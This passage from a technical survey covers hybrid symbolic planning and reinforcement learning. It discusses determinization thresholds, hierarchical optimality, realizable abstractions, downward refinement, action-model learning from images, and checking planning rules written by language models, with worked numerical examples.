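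$$\hat{t}(s) = \hat{v}^*(s) - v^*_m(s) + t(s)$$

For any action that the stochastic model keeps,

$$\hat{q}^*(s,a) \geq q^*_m(s,a) \geq v^*_m(s) - t(s) = \hat{v}^*(s) - \hat{t}(s)$$

so the deterministic model keeps it too. The lowest acceptable value is the same in both models, while the values of the actions can only rise.

Suppose the detour at the closed door now takes 120 seconds, and asking a passer-by works with probability 0.4. The robot can also ring for the caretaker, which takes 30 seconds as well but works only one time in 20. In both cases, going through the open door takes another 10 seconds. The three kinds of model give these values:

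| Action | Stochastic model | Optimistic model | Model with the most likely outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a passer-by | −85 | −40 | −150 |
| Ring for the caretaker | −111 | −40 | −150 |
| Take the detour | −120 | −120 | −120 |

With a threshold of 10, the stochastic model keeps actions worth at least −95, so only asking remains. The new threshold for the optimistic model is −40 + 85 + 10 = 55, which again gives a limit of −95, so both asking and ringing remain.

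When the robot asks for help, most likely nobody helps, so a model based on most likely outcomes underestimates asking, which is the best action. With a threshold of 10, the model keeps only the detour, and the robot loses 35 seconds on every visit. In DARLING, even a much higher limit on plan length would not help, because a request modeled as always failing leaves the robot in the same state, and the plan filter discards any plan that returns to an earlier state.

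Yet the theorem guarantees only that a suitable threshold exists, and in any model with finite values, a wide enough threshold keeps every action. The formula for $\hat{t}$ is more informative, but it contains $v^*_m$, so a designer has to solve the stochastic model to use it. The resulting threshold may also be too wide to be useful. Suppose asking works with a probability of only 0.1. The detour is then the best choice at −120, and asking is worth −139. A threshold of 10 applied to the stochastic model's values would keep only the detour. In the optimistic model, however, asking and ringing are still worth −40, so the threshold must be at least 80 to keep the detour, and any such threshold keeps all three actions.

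DARLING uses a fixed $\mu$ instead, and Leonetti and colleagues write that without knowing the true values, there is no guarantee that the learner can find the best policy. Their theorem also covers only which actions remain, and an optimistic model can be a poor guide for choosing among them. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024) describes a common kind of optimistic model in which the planner can choose each action's outcome. Such a model produces bad policies when the useful outcomes are unlikely, and the usual remedy is to add a cost for relying on them.

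Sometimes a pessimistic model is the best one to plan with. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, discuss a problem in which a car may get a flat tyre after every move. Only some places have spare tyres, and only one route to the goal has spares everywhere. A planner that assumes a flat tyre after every move finds the best policy on a map of any size, while one that assumes no flat tyres takes the shortest route. DARLING's learner could correct this mistake from experience, but only if the safe route is short enough to be in the partial policy.

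### Leaving a room by the wrong door

A system that divides a task into subtasks can miss the best policy even if it removes no actions. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two kinds of optimality for such systems:

- A policy is **hierarchically optimal** if no other policy that fits the given hierarchy of subtasks collects more reward.
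- A policy is **recursively optimal** if the policy of each subtask is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses.

His example has two rooms connected by an upper and a lower door. A robot in the left room has to reach a goal in the right room, and each move has a reward of −1. The first subtask is to leave the left room, and the second is to go to the goal. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door.

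Suppose the robot is 5 moves from the upper door and 3 from the lower one. The first subtask ends at either door, so its best policy is to take the lower door. The whole route then takes 3 + 6 = 9 moves, while the route through the upper door takes only 5 + 2 = 7. Each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, so the result is recursively optimal, but it is not hierarchically optimal.

The designer can correct this by adding a reward of −2 for leaving through the upper door and −6 for leaving through the lower one. The robot then compares −7 with −9 and takes the upper door. But −2 and −6 are the values of the two doors under the best policy, and the designer usually doesn't know these values. An earlier method by Dean and Lin starts with guesses and improves them by solving the whole problem repeatedly, which can take as long as solving it without subtasks.

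The condition for ending a subtask can also cause errors. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the second subtask ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right room. From most squares in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot leaves through the door and ends up walking back and forth between the rooms forever.

Dietterich still aims for recursive optimality, because the robot can then learn each subtask without considering what comes next and reuse it elsewhere. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that, where it matters, the designer can restore hierarchical optimality by adding the relevant features of the state to a subtask.

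If a hybrid planner's only action for leaving a room is `leave(left_room)`, its option learns to take the nearest door, even if the other door is on a better route. The symbolic layer can avoid this by having one action for each door. With `leaveBy(upper)` and `leaveBy(lower)`, a higher level chooses the door and can compare whole routes. DARLING does not have this problem because it has no separate subtask rewards, and its learner credits each choice with the reward for the rest of the route.

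Another loss arises because an option normally runs until it finishes, even if the robot learns on the way that another option would be better. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, choosing again at every step is an optimal way to carry out a policy. Giving the learner the basic actions alongside the options removes the restriction, so the learner converges to the best policy of the full MDP, but Dietterich warns that the extra choice can slow learning.

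### Abstractions with a guarantee

Most hybrids with a symbolic planner have no bound on how much reward they lose. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) attributes this to the difficulty of matching logical descriptions to random outcomes and discounted rewards. It replaces the logical model with a small MDP whose states are blocks of low-level states, such as rooms. This approach extends *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020), which gave conditions under which options tied to such blocks preserve near-optimal policies.

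The small MDP has to satisfy two conditions:

- It is **realizable** if, for every action in it, some option achieves nearly what the small MDP predicts. The parameter $\alpha$ limits how far the option's reward may fall short. The parameter $\beta$ limits how far its discounted probability of reaching each neighbouring block may fall short.
- It is **admissible** if it is optimistic, so that no option does better than the small MDP predicts. Otherwise, an MDP that predicted no reward and no progress would count as realizable.

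Both conditions must hold from every low-level state in which the robot can enter the block. The prediction may depend on which block the robot came from, because a robot that enters a room from the north may be farther from the exit than one that enters from the east.

Suppose the goal in the two-room maze is a block of its own and $\gamma = 0.95$. From the upper door, the robot reaches the goal in 2 moves, with a discounted probability of $0.95^2$, or about 0.90. From the lower door it needs 6 moves, which gives about 0.74. The robot comes from the left room in both cases, so the small MDP has to use the same prediction for both doors. To be admissible, that prediction must be at least 0.90, which is 0.17 too high for the lower door. The designer can avoid the error by dividing the right room into two blocks, one for each door.

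If both conditions hold, the designer can find the best policy of the small MDP and replace each of its actions with a matching option. The result loses at most

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\bar\gamma)+\beta\bar S}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar\gamma)}$$

compared with the best policy of the full MDP. Here $\bar S$ is the number of blocks and $\bar\gamma$ is the discount factor of the small MDP. The number of low-level states does not appear, so the bound also applies to continuous spaces.

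The bound is very loose, however. Cipollone and colleagues use an example with three blocks, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a tolerance of 0.09 for the discounted probabilities. Their formal definition multiplies these probabilities by $1-\gamma$, so $\beta$ is 0.0045. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\bar\gamma = 0.95$, the bound is 108. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 20, and the bound is uninformative here.

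A smaller $\bar\gamma$ tightens the bound, but Cipollone and colleagues prove that $\bar\gamma$ can be lowered only if the robot stays in each block for a long time and rewards are rare. If the quickest option takes 11 steps to leave a block, $\bar\gamma$ can fall no lower than about 0.57. The bound is then about 12.5, still more than half the maximum.

Cipollone and colleagues also present RARL, an algorithm that learns the options, starting from a small MDP. It finds the small MDP's best policy and follows it. When the policy calls for an action that has no option yet, RARL trains one to collect as much reward as possible inside the block while reaching the neighbouring blocks with nearly the predicted probabilities. If the option earns much less than predicted, RARL lowers the reward in the small MDP and plans again. With three blocks and two actions, it learns at most $3^2 \times 2 =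 18$ options, one for each combination of previous block, current block and action.

Cipollone and colleagues prove that, with high probability, RARL is near-optimal in all but a limited number of episodes. The proof assumes that:

- the method for training the options is reliable and needs a limited number of samples;
- the small MDP is admissible, and its transition probabilities are nearly achievable;
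- options remain good enough when the robot later begins to enter a block in different places.

RARL can therefore correct rewards that are too high, but not badly wrong transition probabilities or a poor division into blocks. A default such as "doors are open" violates the second assumption wherever doors are often closed, because the small MDP would predict moves through doorways that no option can make. The paper is purely theoretical.

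*Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, assumes that rewards are sparse and that the division into subtasks is already known. It bounds the total reward a learner loses while searching for the best hierarchical policy that fits those subtasks, so the bound does not cover any loss from a poor choice of subtasks.

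## Errors between the two layers and how the symbolic model is repaired

The bounds in the previous section assume that the state mapping is correct and that low-level behaviour is close to what the symbolic model predicts. When either assumption fails, training the learner further may not help, because the error is in the rules or the mapping.

### A correct rule applied to the wrong state

Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, describe a robot that picks up block A while its gripper is outside the camera's view. The next image does not show the block in the gripper, so a state mapping that interprets each image separately may conclude that the gripper is empty. The planner may then send the robot to pick up block B while it still holds A, even though the planner's rule that the gripper must be empty to pick up a block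 is correct. A shield can fail in the same way because its guarantee depends on correct observations.

The mapping can avoid this by also using what the robot did. Suppose a pick-up works 90% of the time. When the gripper is partly hidden, the vision software reports "empty" in 60% of the cases in which the robot holds a block, and in 90% of the cases in which it does not. After a report of "empty", Bayes' rule still gives a probability of

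$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.86$$

that the robot holds the block. Someone has to measure these error rates first, as the designers of LCORPP did for their neural network. NSAM, the learned action mask, improves the mapping itself with labels for moves that broke a constraint.

### One symbolic state for situations that behave differently

Even a correct mapping can leave out something that matters. If $o(s)$ is the symbolic state of the low-level state $s$, the transition probabilities between two symbolic states $x$ and $x'$ are averages:

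$$T_m(x,a,x') = \sum_{s:\,o(s)=x} w(s) \sum_{s':\,o(s')=x'} T(s,a,s')$$

The weight $w(s)$ is the probability of being in $s$, given that the symbolic state is $x$. If this weight depends on earlier events, the upper level is not Markov, and no fixed table of probabilities describes it correctly.

In the delivery robot example, asking for help at the closed door takes 30 seconds, going through takes 10, and the detour takes 60. Suppose the corridor is busy on three visits out of four, when a request for help works with probability 0.9, and quiet on the rest, when a request works with probability 0.1. The symbolic state is "at the closed door" in both cases.

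The robot's first request to open the door works with probability 0.7 on average. If an MDP uses this probability for every request, its optimal policy is to keep asking until the door opens, with a predicted average time of about 53 seconds. But after one failed request, the corridor is probably quiet, and the next request works with probability 0.3. A robot that keeps asking needs 43 seconds on busy visits and 310 on quiet ones, for an average of 110. The best policy is to ask once and take the detour if the request fails, for an average of 55 seconds.

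A learner that sees only this symbolic state may not settle on any policy. If it always asks until the door opens, most of its requests happen on quiet visits. Only 30% of all its requests then work, so the detour looks better. Once it mostly takes the detour, nearly all of its occasional requests are first requests. About 70% of these work, so asking looks better again. Adding a fluent that records whether a request has failed during this visit removes the problem, because the learner can then ask once and stop asking if that request fails.

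A missing predicate caused the same difficulty in a grid world based on *Minecraft*. In *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022), an agent needs rubber and can get it only by placing a tap in front of a rubber tree. The agent has to stand one block away from the tree to place the tap, but its rules have no predicate for that position, so the symbolic layer cannot plan to go there. A learner that senses distances can still find the position by trial and error.

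### Plans with no executable version

Suppose the abstract rules describe a building's doors but not whether they are locked. The planner returns a plan that goes through a locked door with no key, although another route exists. The plan is valid at the abstract level, but no sequence of low-level steps can carry it out.

*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) names the condition that rules this out. A hierarchy has the property if, whenever an executable plan exists, every abstract plan can be turned into an executable one without changing the abstract plan. The paper also gives conditions that guarantee the property and can be checked in polynomial time. These apply to hierarchies in the style of ABSTRIPS, an early planner that creates its abstract levels by dropping some preconditions.

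The downward refinement property often fails in practice. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang calculated how much extra search this causes. In their model, a planner moves from the most abstract level to the most detailed one. At each level, it inserts $k$ more detailed actions into each gap between the current plan's actions. Each plan has $B$ alternative refinements, and with probability $p$ a plan can be refined to the next level. If $p=1$, the property holds and the planner never has to return to a more abstract level.

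The table applies their formulas to a hierarchy with four levels, $k=3$ and $B=10$, in which the finished plan has 81 actions:

| Probability $p$ that a plan can be refined | Average number of gaps to fill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 0.9 | about 320 |
| 0.5 | about 930 |
| 0.05 | about 310 |

Intermediate values of $p$ are worst because the planner often works through several levels before it finds that a plan leads nowhere. When $p$ is very small, it finds dead ends early. When $p$ is between $1/B$ and 1, each additional level multiplies the extra work by about $pB$. Bacchus and Yang note that most plans have many possible refinements, so $1/B$ is close to 0 and hierarchies without the property usually fall into this range. In their experiments with two planners, abstraction sometimes slowed the search. They also found that it usually helps if $p$ rises towards the detailed levels, because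 the planner then rarely fails after most of the work is done. It therefore helps to settle the details most likely to cause failure at an early, abstract level.

The model assumes that the planner can fill each gap separately. This is harder for robots because a single symbolic action stands for infinitely many movements. *An Anytime Hierarchical Approach for Stochastic Task and Motion Planning* (2021) gives the example of placing a cup on a table, which is a different motion problem for every position of the cup. If 5% of the positions are reachable, a planner that tries 20 random positions will find no reachable one 36% of the time, and may then discard a plan that would have worked.

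One way to deal with this is for the designer to prove that the abstract model is sound, meaning that every abstract plan has an executable version. According to *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, the planner can then refine the actions one by one without backtracking. For a plan of five actions with ten possible refinements each, it checks at most 50 refinements instead of up to 100,000 combinations. REBA's conditions for a refinement serve the same purpose.

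The other way is to accept that downward refinement fails. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) does this because abstractions learned from data usually lose geometric information. It requires only that each symbolic action has its predicted effect from at least one low-level state, whereas downward refinement requires this from every state in which the action applies. The planner must then be able to try other movements or another abstract plan.

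### Probable beliefs recorded as facts

REBA records the likely result of an action as a certain fact. Suppose the robot looks for a textbook in the main library and overlooks it. The history now contains a false record that the book is not there, so the robot searches the auxiliary library, the office and the kitchen. Once it has failed to find the book in those places too, the history rules out all four locations. No answer set is consistent with that history, and the robot reports that the goal is impossible.

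The risk grows with the number of recorded facts. If a robot commits to ten beliefs that each have a probability of 0.95, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If ten beliefs are each correct with probability 0.9 and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 65%. At 0.99 per belief the chance is about 10%, and keeping it below 5% requires about 0.995. Errors with a common cause, such as a badly adjusted camera, tend to occur together. If each belief is correct with probability 0.95 and all ten are right or wrong together, the chance of any error is only 5%. At 0.95 per belief, that chance cannot exceed 50%, however the errors are related.

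Running a second test before each commitment makes errors much less likely. If a test is right 95% of the time and both answers were equally likely beforehand, one test gives a probability of 0.95, and two tests that agree give 0.997. The chance of an error among ten commitments then falls from 40% to under 3%. This requires at least ten more tests, and it works only if the second test does not repeat the first one's mistake, so the robot should look from a different angle.

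CORPP avoids the commitment by passing its probabilities to the POMDP without rounding them, which is practical because its POMDP is small. In REBA, the designer could add a consistency-restoring rule that lets the solver reject a recorded observation. The robot would then conclude that it had overlooked the book, but only after searching the other three rooms, because the solver uses such rules as a last resort.

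### A precondition missing from the rules

*Knowledge Representation and Interactive Learning of Domain Knowledge for Human-Robot Interaction* (Sridharan and Meadows, 2018) describes a robot that has to bring a textbook from a library to an office. The plan fails because the rules do not include the fact that the robot's electromagnetic arm cannot lift heavy books.

An ordinary learner would find out that picking up this book does not work. Sridharan and Meadows want a general rule, which in simplified notation looks like this:

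```
impossible pickup(R,O) if arm_type(R,electromagnetic),
                          weight(O,heavy)
```

The robot collects examples by trying actions, recording unexpected results, and using people's descriptions of what other robots do. It turns these examples into rules with decision trees and relational reinforcement learning, which estimates values for kinds of objects instead of individual ones. It adds the rules to the ASP program, where they affect all later plans. The simulated domain has about 11 million combinations of fluents, so ASP also limits which objects and attributes the robot experiments with.

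The people must describe one action at a time. Their descriptions may be vague but not deliberately false, and the other robots must have the same abilities as the learner. The attributes "heavy" and "electromagnetic" must already be in the vocabulary. Without them, the robot could record the failures but not express the rule that explains them.

### Learning action models from recordings

A system can learn preconditions and effects from recorded examples instead of waiting for failures. *Creativity of AI* (Zhuo, Deng and colleagues, 2021) does this during reinforcement learning with a system called SORL. SORL creates a new action whenever the symbolic state changes. The action's preconditions are everything that was true before the change, and its effect is the difference between the two states.

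When the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* walks from the middle ladder to the right ladder while the key is still in the room, SORL learns that the walk requires the key to be there, so it needs a second action for the same walk when the key is gone. Ten irrelevant yes-or-no facts could produce 1,024 versions of one action, although versions with the same effect share one learned policy. A person still provides the propositions and the state mapping.

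NeSyAM, the method of Kikaj and colleagues, learns from images, some of which hide part of the scene. Each recording consists of a series of images, the action taken after each image, and a complete symbolic description of the final state. For every combination of an action and a predicate, NeSyAM estimates the probabilities of four roles:

- **Precondition:** the fact must be true and stays true.
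- **Added:** the fact is false before the action and true afterwards.
- **Deleted:** the fact must be true and becomes false.
- **Not involved:** the action has nothing to do with the fact.

For example, picking up a block adds `holding` and deletes `onTable`. If $p_P$, $p_A$, $p_D$ and $p_N$ are the probabilities of the four roles, the probability that a fact is true after the action is

$$\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_N} \text{ if it was false before}, \qquad \frac{p_N+p_P}{p_N+p_P+p_D} \text{ if it was true before.}$$

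The denominators leave out the roles that are impossible in each case. A false fact cannot have been a precondition, and NeSyAM does not allow an action to add a fact that is already true. If all four roles have probability 0.25, a false fact becomes true with probability 1/2 and a true fact stays true with probability 2/3. If `holding` is false, with $p_A=0.7$ and probability 0.1 for each of the other three roles, it becomes true with probability 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

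Training works as follows:

1. A neural network estimates the initial symbolic state from the first image.
2. NeSyAM samples possible courses of events by applying the recorded actions one after another with the formula above.
3. A second network measures how well each course of events fits the images, and NeSyAM compares its end with the known final state.
4. Training adjusts the networks and the role probabilities so that courses of events that fit become more likely.

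Suppose the gripper is hidden while the robot picks up block A and stacks it on block B. No image shows the robot holding A, but in the final description A is on B. The best explanation is that the robot held A, so the end of the recording helps NeSyAM learn what happened in the middle.

ROSAME-I, the earlier method that Kikaj and colleagues used for comparison, interprets each image separately and then compares neighbouring images, so a hidden gripper directly produces a wrong fact. They tested both on six problems, including blocks, the Towers of Hanoi and a sliding puzzle, with three runs each. The table shows how many roles each method identified correctly:

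| | Complete images | Random parts hidden | Parts relevant to the action hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyAM, 90 preconditions and effects | 90.0 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| ROSAME-I, 90 preconditions and effects | 87.0 | 61.3 | 68.0 |
| NeSyAM, all 191 roles | 118.3 | 124.7 | 113.7 |
| ROSAME-I, all 191 roles | 183.3 | 107.7 | 127.0 |

NeSyAM finds nearly every real precondition and effect, even with hidden parts. But it wrongly gives the fact a role in 65 to 77 of the 101 combinations where the action and the fact are unrelated, because the recordings contain only successful actions. If the lights were on every time a robot opened a door, the recordings cannot show whether opening the door requires the lights to be on. Unlike NeSyAM, ROSAME-I has a built-in preference that settles such cases.

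For a hybrid planner, a false precondition may do more harm than a missing one. If the rules omit a real precondition, an action eventually fails and the robot can learn from the failure. But if the rules wrongly require the lights to be on to open a door, the planner never suggests opening one in the dark, so the robot gets no evidence against the rule. Kikaj and colleagues suggest preferring models with fewer preconditions, or recording actions in more varied conditions. They measured only how many roles were correct and did not run a planner on the learned models.

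NeSyAM also handled larger problems better than ROSAME-I. With eight blocks instead of five, and complete images, NeSyAM still identified all 18 preconditions and effects, while ROSAME-I dropped from 18 to about 8. NeSyAM's training time rose from 31 to 56 minutes. Sampling two courses of events worked as well as sampling 256 and took 40% of the time.

A person still has to supply the list of predicates, the names and objects of all recorded actions, and the description of the final state. The first image must also be complete.

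### Learning a new action after a failure

Recordings are of little use if nobody has ever performed the missing action. Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2020), in *SPOTTER*, let the agent discover it. Their agent has to unlock a door that is blocked by a ball. Its rules include going to an object, picking it up and putting it down. But the rules leave open whether an object blocks the door after the agent has put it down, so no plan can rely on the door being clear. SPOTTER then proceeds as follows:

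1. The planner searches for a plan. If it finds none, the agent explores with basic moves.
2. After each move, SPOTTER translates the new state into fluents and checks whether the planner can now reach the goal. Sooner or later the agent moves the ball aside by chance, and a plan exists.
3. SPOTTER works backwards through this plan to find the facts that each remaining part of it needs, such as "the door is not blocked and the agent's hands are free". Each set of facts becomes a subgoal with its own Q-learner, which earns a reward of 1 for reaching it.
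4. SPOTTER looks for preconditions under which a learner reaches its subgoal reliably. It accepts a set of preconditions if the average value of the states that satisfy them is above 0.9.
5. The subgoal and its preconditions become a new action in the planning model.

Sarathy and colleagues tested this in ten runs on three puzzles. In the first puzzle the door was clear, and planning was almost always enough. In the second, the ball blocked the door, and SPOTTER learned to move it within 20,000 episodes. In the third, the agent had to reach a square behind the blocked door, and SPOTTER planned with the new action without further learning. Three versions of Q-learning, two of which could use the same programmed skills, needed about 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes. But in the long run the Q-learning versions can collect more reward than SPOTTER in any single puzzle, because dividing a task into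 subgoals can make the solution less efficient.

Step 4 can hide the fact that one symbolic state covers different situations. If nine out of ten states have a value of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.2, the average is 0.91, and SPOTTER accepts the action although it usually fails in the tenth state. The learned policy also depends on exact positions. Sarathy and colleagues note that moving the door by one square would make the policy useless, although the symbolic description would stay the same. SPOTTER still needs the fluents, the state mapping and working programs for the original actions. In the tests, all actions had deterministic results.

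RAPid-Learn handles plans in which one action stops working. After each action, it checks whether the action had its expected effects. If not, a learner takes over. The learner gets a reward of 1,000 for reaching a state that has the missing effects, or those of a suitable later action, and from which the planner can reach the goal. If the state has these effects but the goal is no longer reachable, the reward is −350 and the attempt ends. Every other step gives a reward of −1. During exploration, the two guided versions of the method favour new actions and the one that failed.

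In the tests, the agent had to craft a pogo stick in a 12 by 12 grid after something had changed, for example because the crafting table was on fire. Goel and colleagues compared three versions of RAPid-Learn with two learners that had already mastered the task before the change:

| Change | Steps to adapt, fastest version of RAPid-Learn | Steps to adapt, faster of the two other learners |
|---|---|---|
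| Trees break only with an axe, which the agent must find | 1,300 | 98,000 |
| Crafting table on fire, water somewhere in the grid | 4,400 | 167,000 |
| Trees yield planks instead of logs | 1,700 | 69,000 |
| Rubber only with a tap placed in front of a rubber tree | 28,500 | Neither learned the task |

When trees yielded planks, random exploration adapted sooner than the guided versions and had the highest success rate. In the axe test, the fastest version was less reliable afterward, succeeding in 85% of later trials while the other learners succeeded in 90% or more. The comparison also reflects the planner's knowledge of the rest of the task, which the other learners did not have in this form.

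RAPid-Learn stores the new skill as a replacement for the failed action but does not change the symbolic description. The planner therefore makes the same plan next time and cannot use the skill for anything else. In the rubber-tree test, the new skill caused a later action to fail, and the agent had to learn a second one. Goel and colleagues list turning learned skills into symbolic actions as future work. Their method assumes that the planner can always find a plan before the failure.

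### Learned skills that become symbolic actions

A system can avoid a mismatch between a skill and its description by learning the two together. *Learning Temporally Extended Skills in Continuous Domains as Symbolic Actions for Planning* (Achterhold, Krimmel and Stueckler, 2022) does this for board games that a robot arm plays. One game is *Lights Out*, in which pushing a field switches that field and its neighbours on or off, and the goal is to turn all 25 off. The system, SEADS, receives the symbolic state of the board but no list of moves.

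SEADS trains $K$ skills and a model $q$ that predicts the new board $z'$ from the old board $z$ and the skill $k$. A skill ends when the board changes or time runs out. Its reward is basically

$$R(k) = \log\frac{q(z'\mid z,k)}{\sum_{k'} q(z'\mid z,k')} + \log K$$

A skill earns a high reward if its result is predictable and no other skill produces the same result. With 25 skills, a skill with a unique result earns log 25, or about 3.2. If two skills always push the same field, each earns about 2.5, so training favors skills with different results. Achterhold and colleagues also added a bonus for results that the model does not yet predict, because without it the arm failed to find some of the moves.

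After training, a planner searches the model for the shortest sequence of skills that solves the board. The robot executes one skill, observes the board and plans again. With a simulated nine-joint arm, SEADS solved 94.9% of the *Lights Out* boards and 98.8% of the boards in a tile-swapping game. All of these boards could be solved in at most five moves. Two learners without such a model made no progress with this arm. A real robot with a simpler arm solved all 25 test boards after 43.5 hours of training.

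With SEADS, the simulated arm learned an average of 23.6 of the 25 moves in *Lights Out*, so it may be unable to solve some boards. The planner took more than five minutes for boards scrambled by nine or more moves. SEADS needs a correct symbolic state from a person or a device, and it works best in games, where every change on the board is a useful move. In a kitchen, it might also learn unwanted skills, such as knocking over a cup.

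### Planning models written by language models

A language model can write the rules from a description in ordinary language, but the more rules it writes, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. The best model in Balyo and Chrpa's test translated 96% of goals correctly. If a model were equally reliable for each of 20 action laws and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 right only 44% of the time. In the system of Saccon and colleagues, a person therefore checks the rules. Software can do part of this work by returning errors to the language model, which then corrects the rules.

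The kind of check determines which errors it finds. Suppose a language model writes the laws for the door example from the first section:

| Error in the rules | Parser | Solver | Running the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelled keyword | Finds it | – | – |
| Opening a door requires a key, but there is no key | Misses it | Finds no plan | – |
| The robot does not have to face the door | Misses it | Finds a plan | The action fails |
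| Opening a door requires a key, and there is one | Misses it | Finds a longer plan | The plan succeeds |

No check catches the last error, so the robot fetches a key before it opens any closed door. NeSyAM learns the same kind of false precondition from successful recordings. To find such an error, the system has to try an action that the rules forbid, preferably in a simulator, where a failure does no damage. Even when the solver finds no plan, that failure does not identify which law is wrong, and the goal may really be impossible.

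*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) considers the case in which a detailed model already exists and the language model has to produce a simpler one. This makes a stricter test possible, because there is something to compare the new rules with. A mapping assigns a low-level program to each abstract action and a low-level condition to each abstract fluent. The abstraction is sound if it meets two requirements:

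- Whenever the abstract model guarantees that a sequence of actions is executable and reaches a condition, the detailed model must contain an executable version that reaches the corresponding condition.
- Whenever a version of an abstract action may be executable according to the detailed model, the abstract model must also allow for that possibility.

The first requirement excludes plans that have no executable version, and the second excludes false preconditions such as the unnecessary key. A solver can test both requirements on small examples, such as a building with two doors, but a guarantee for buildings of any size needs a proof. Someone also has to supply the detailed model, and the comparison cannot reveal errors in that model.
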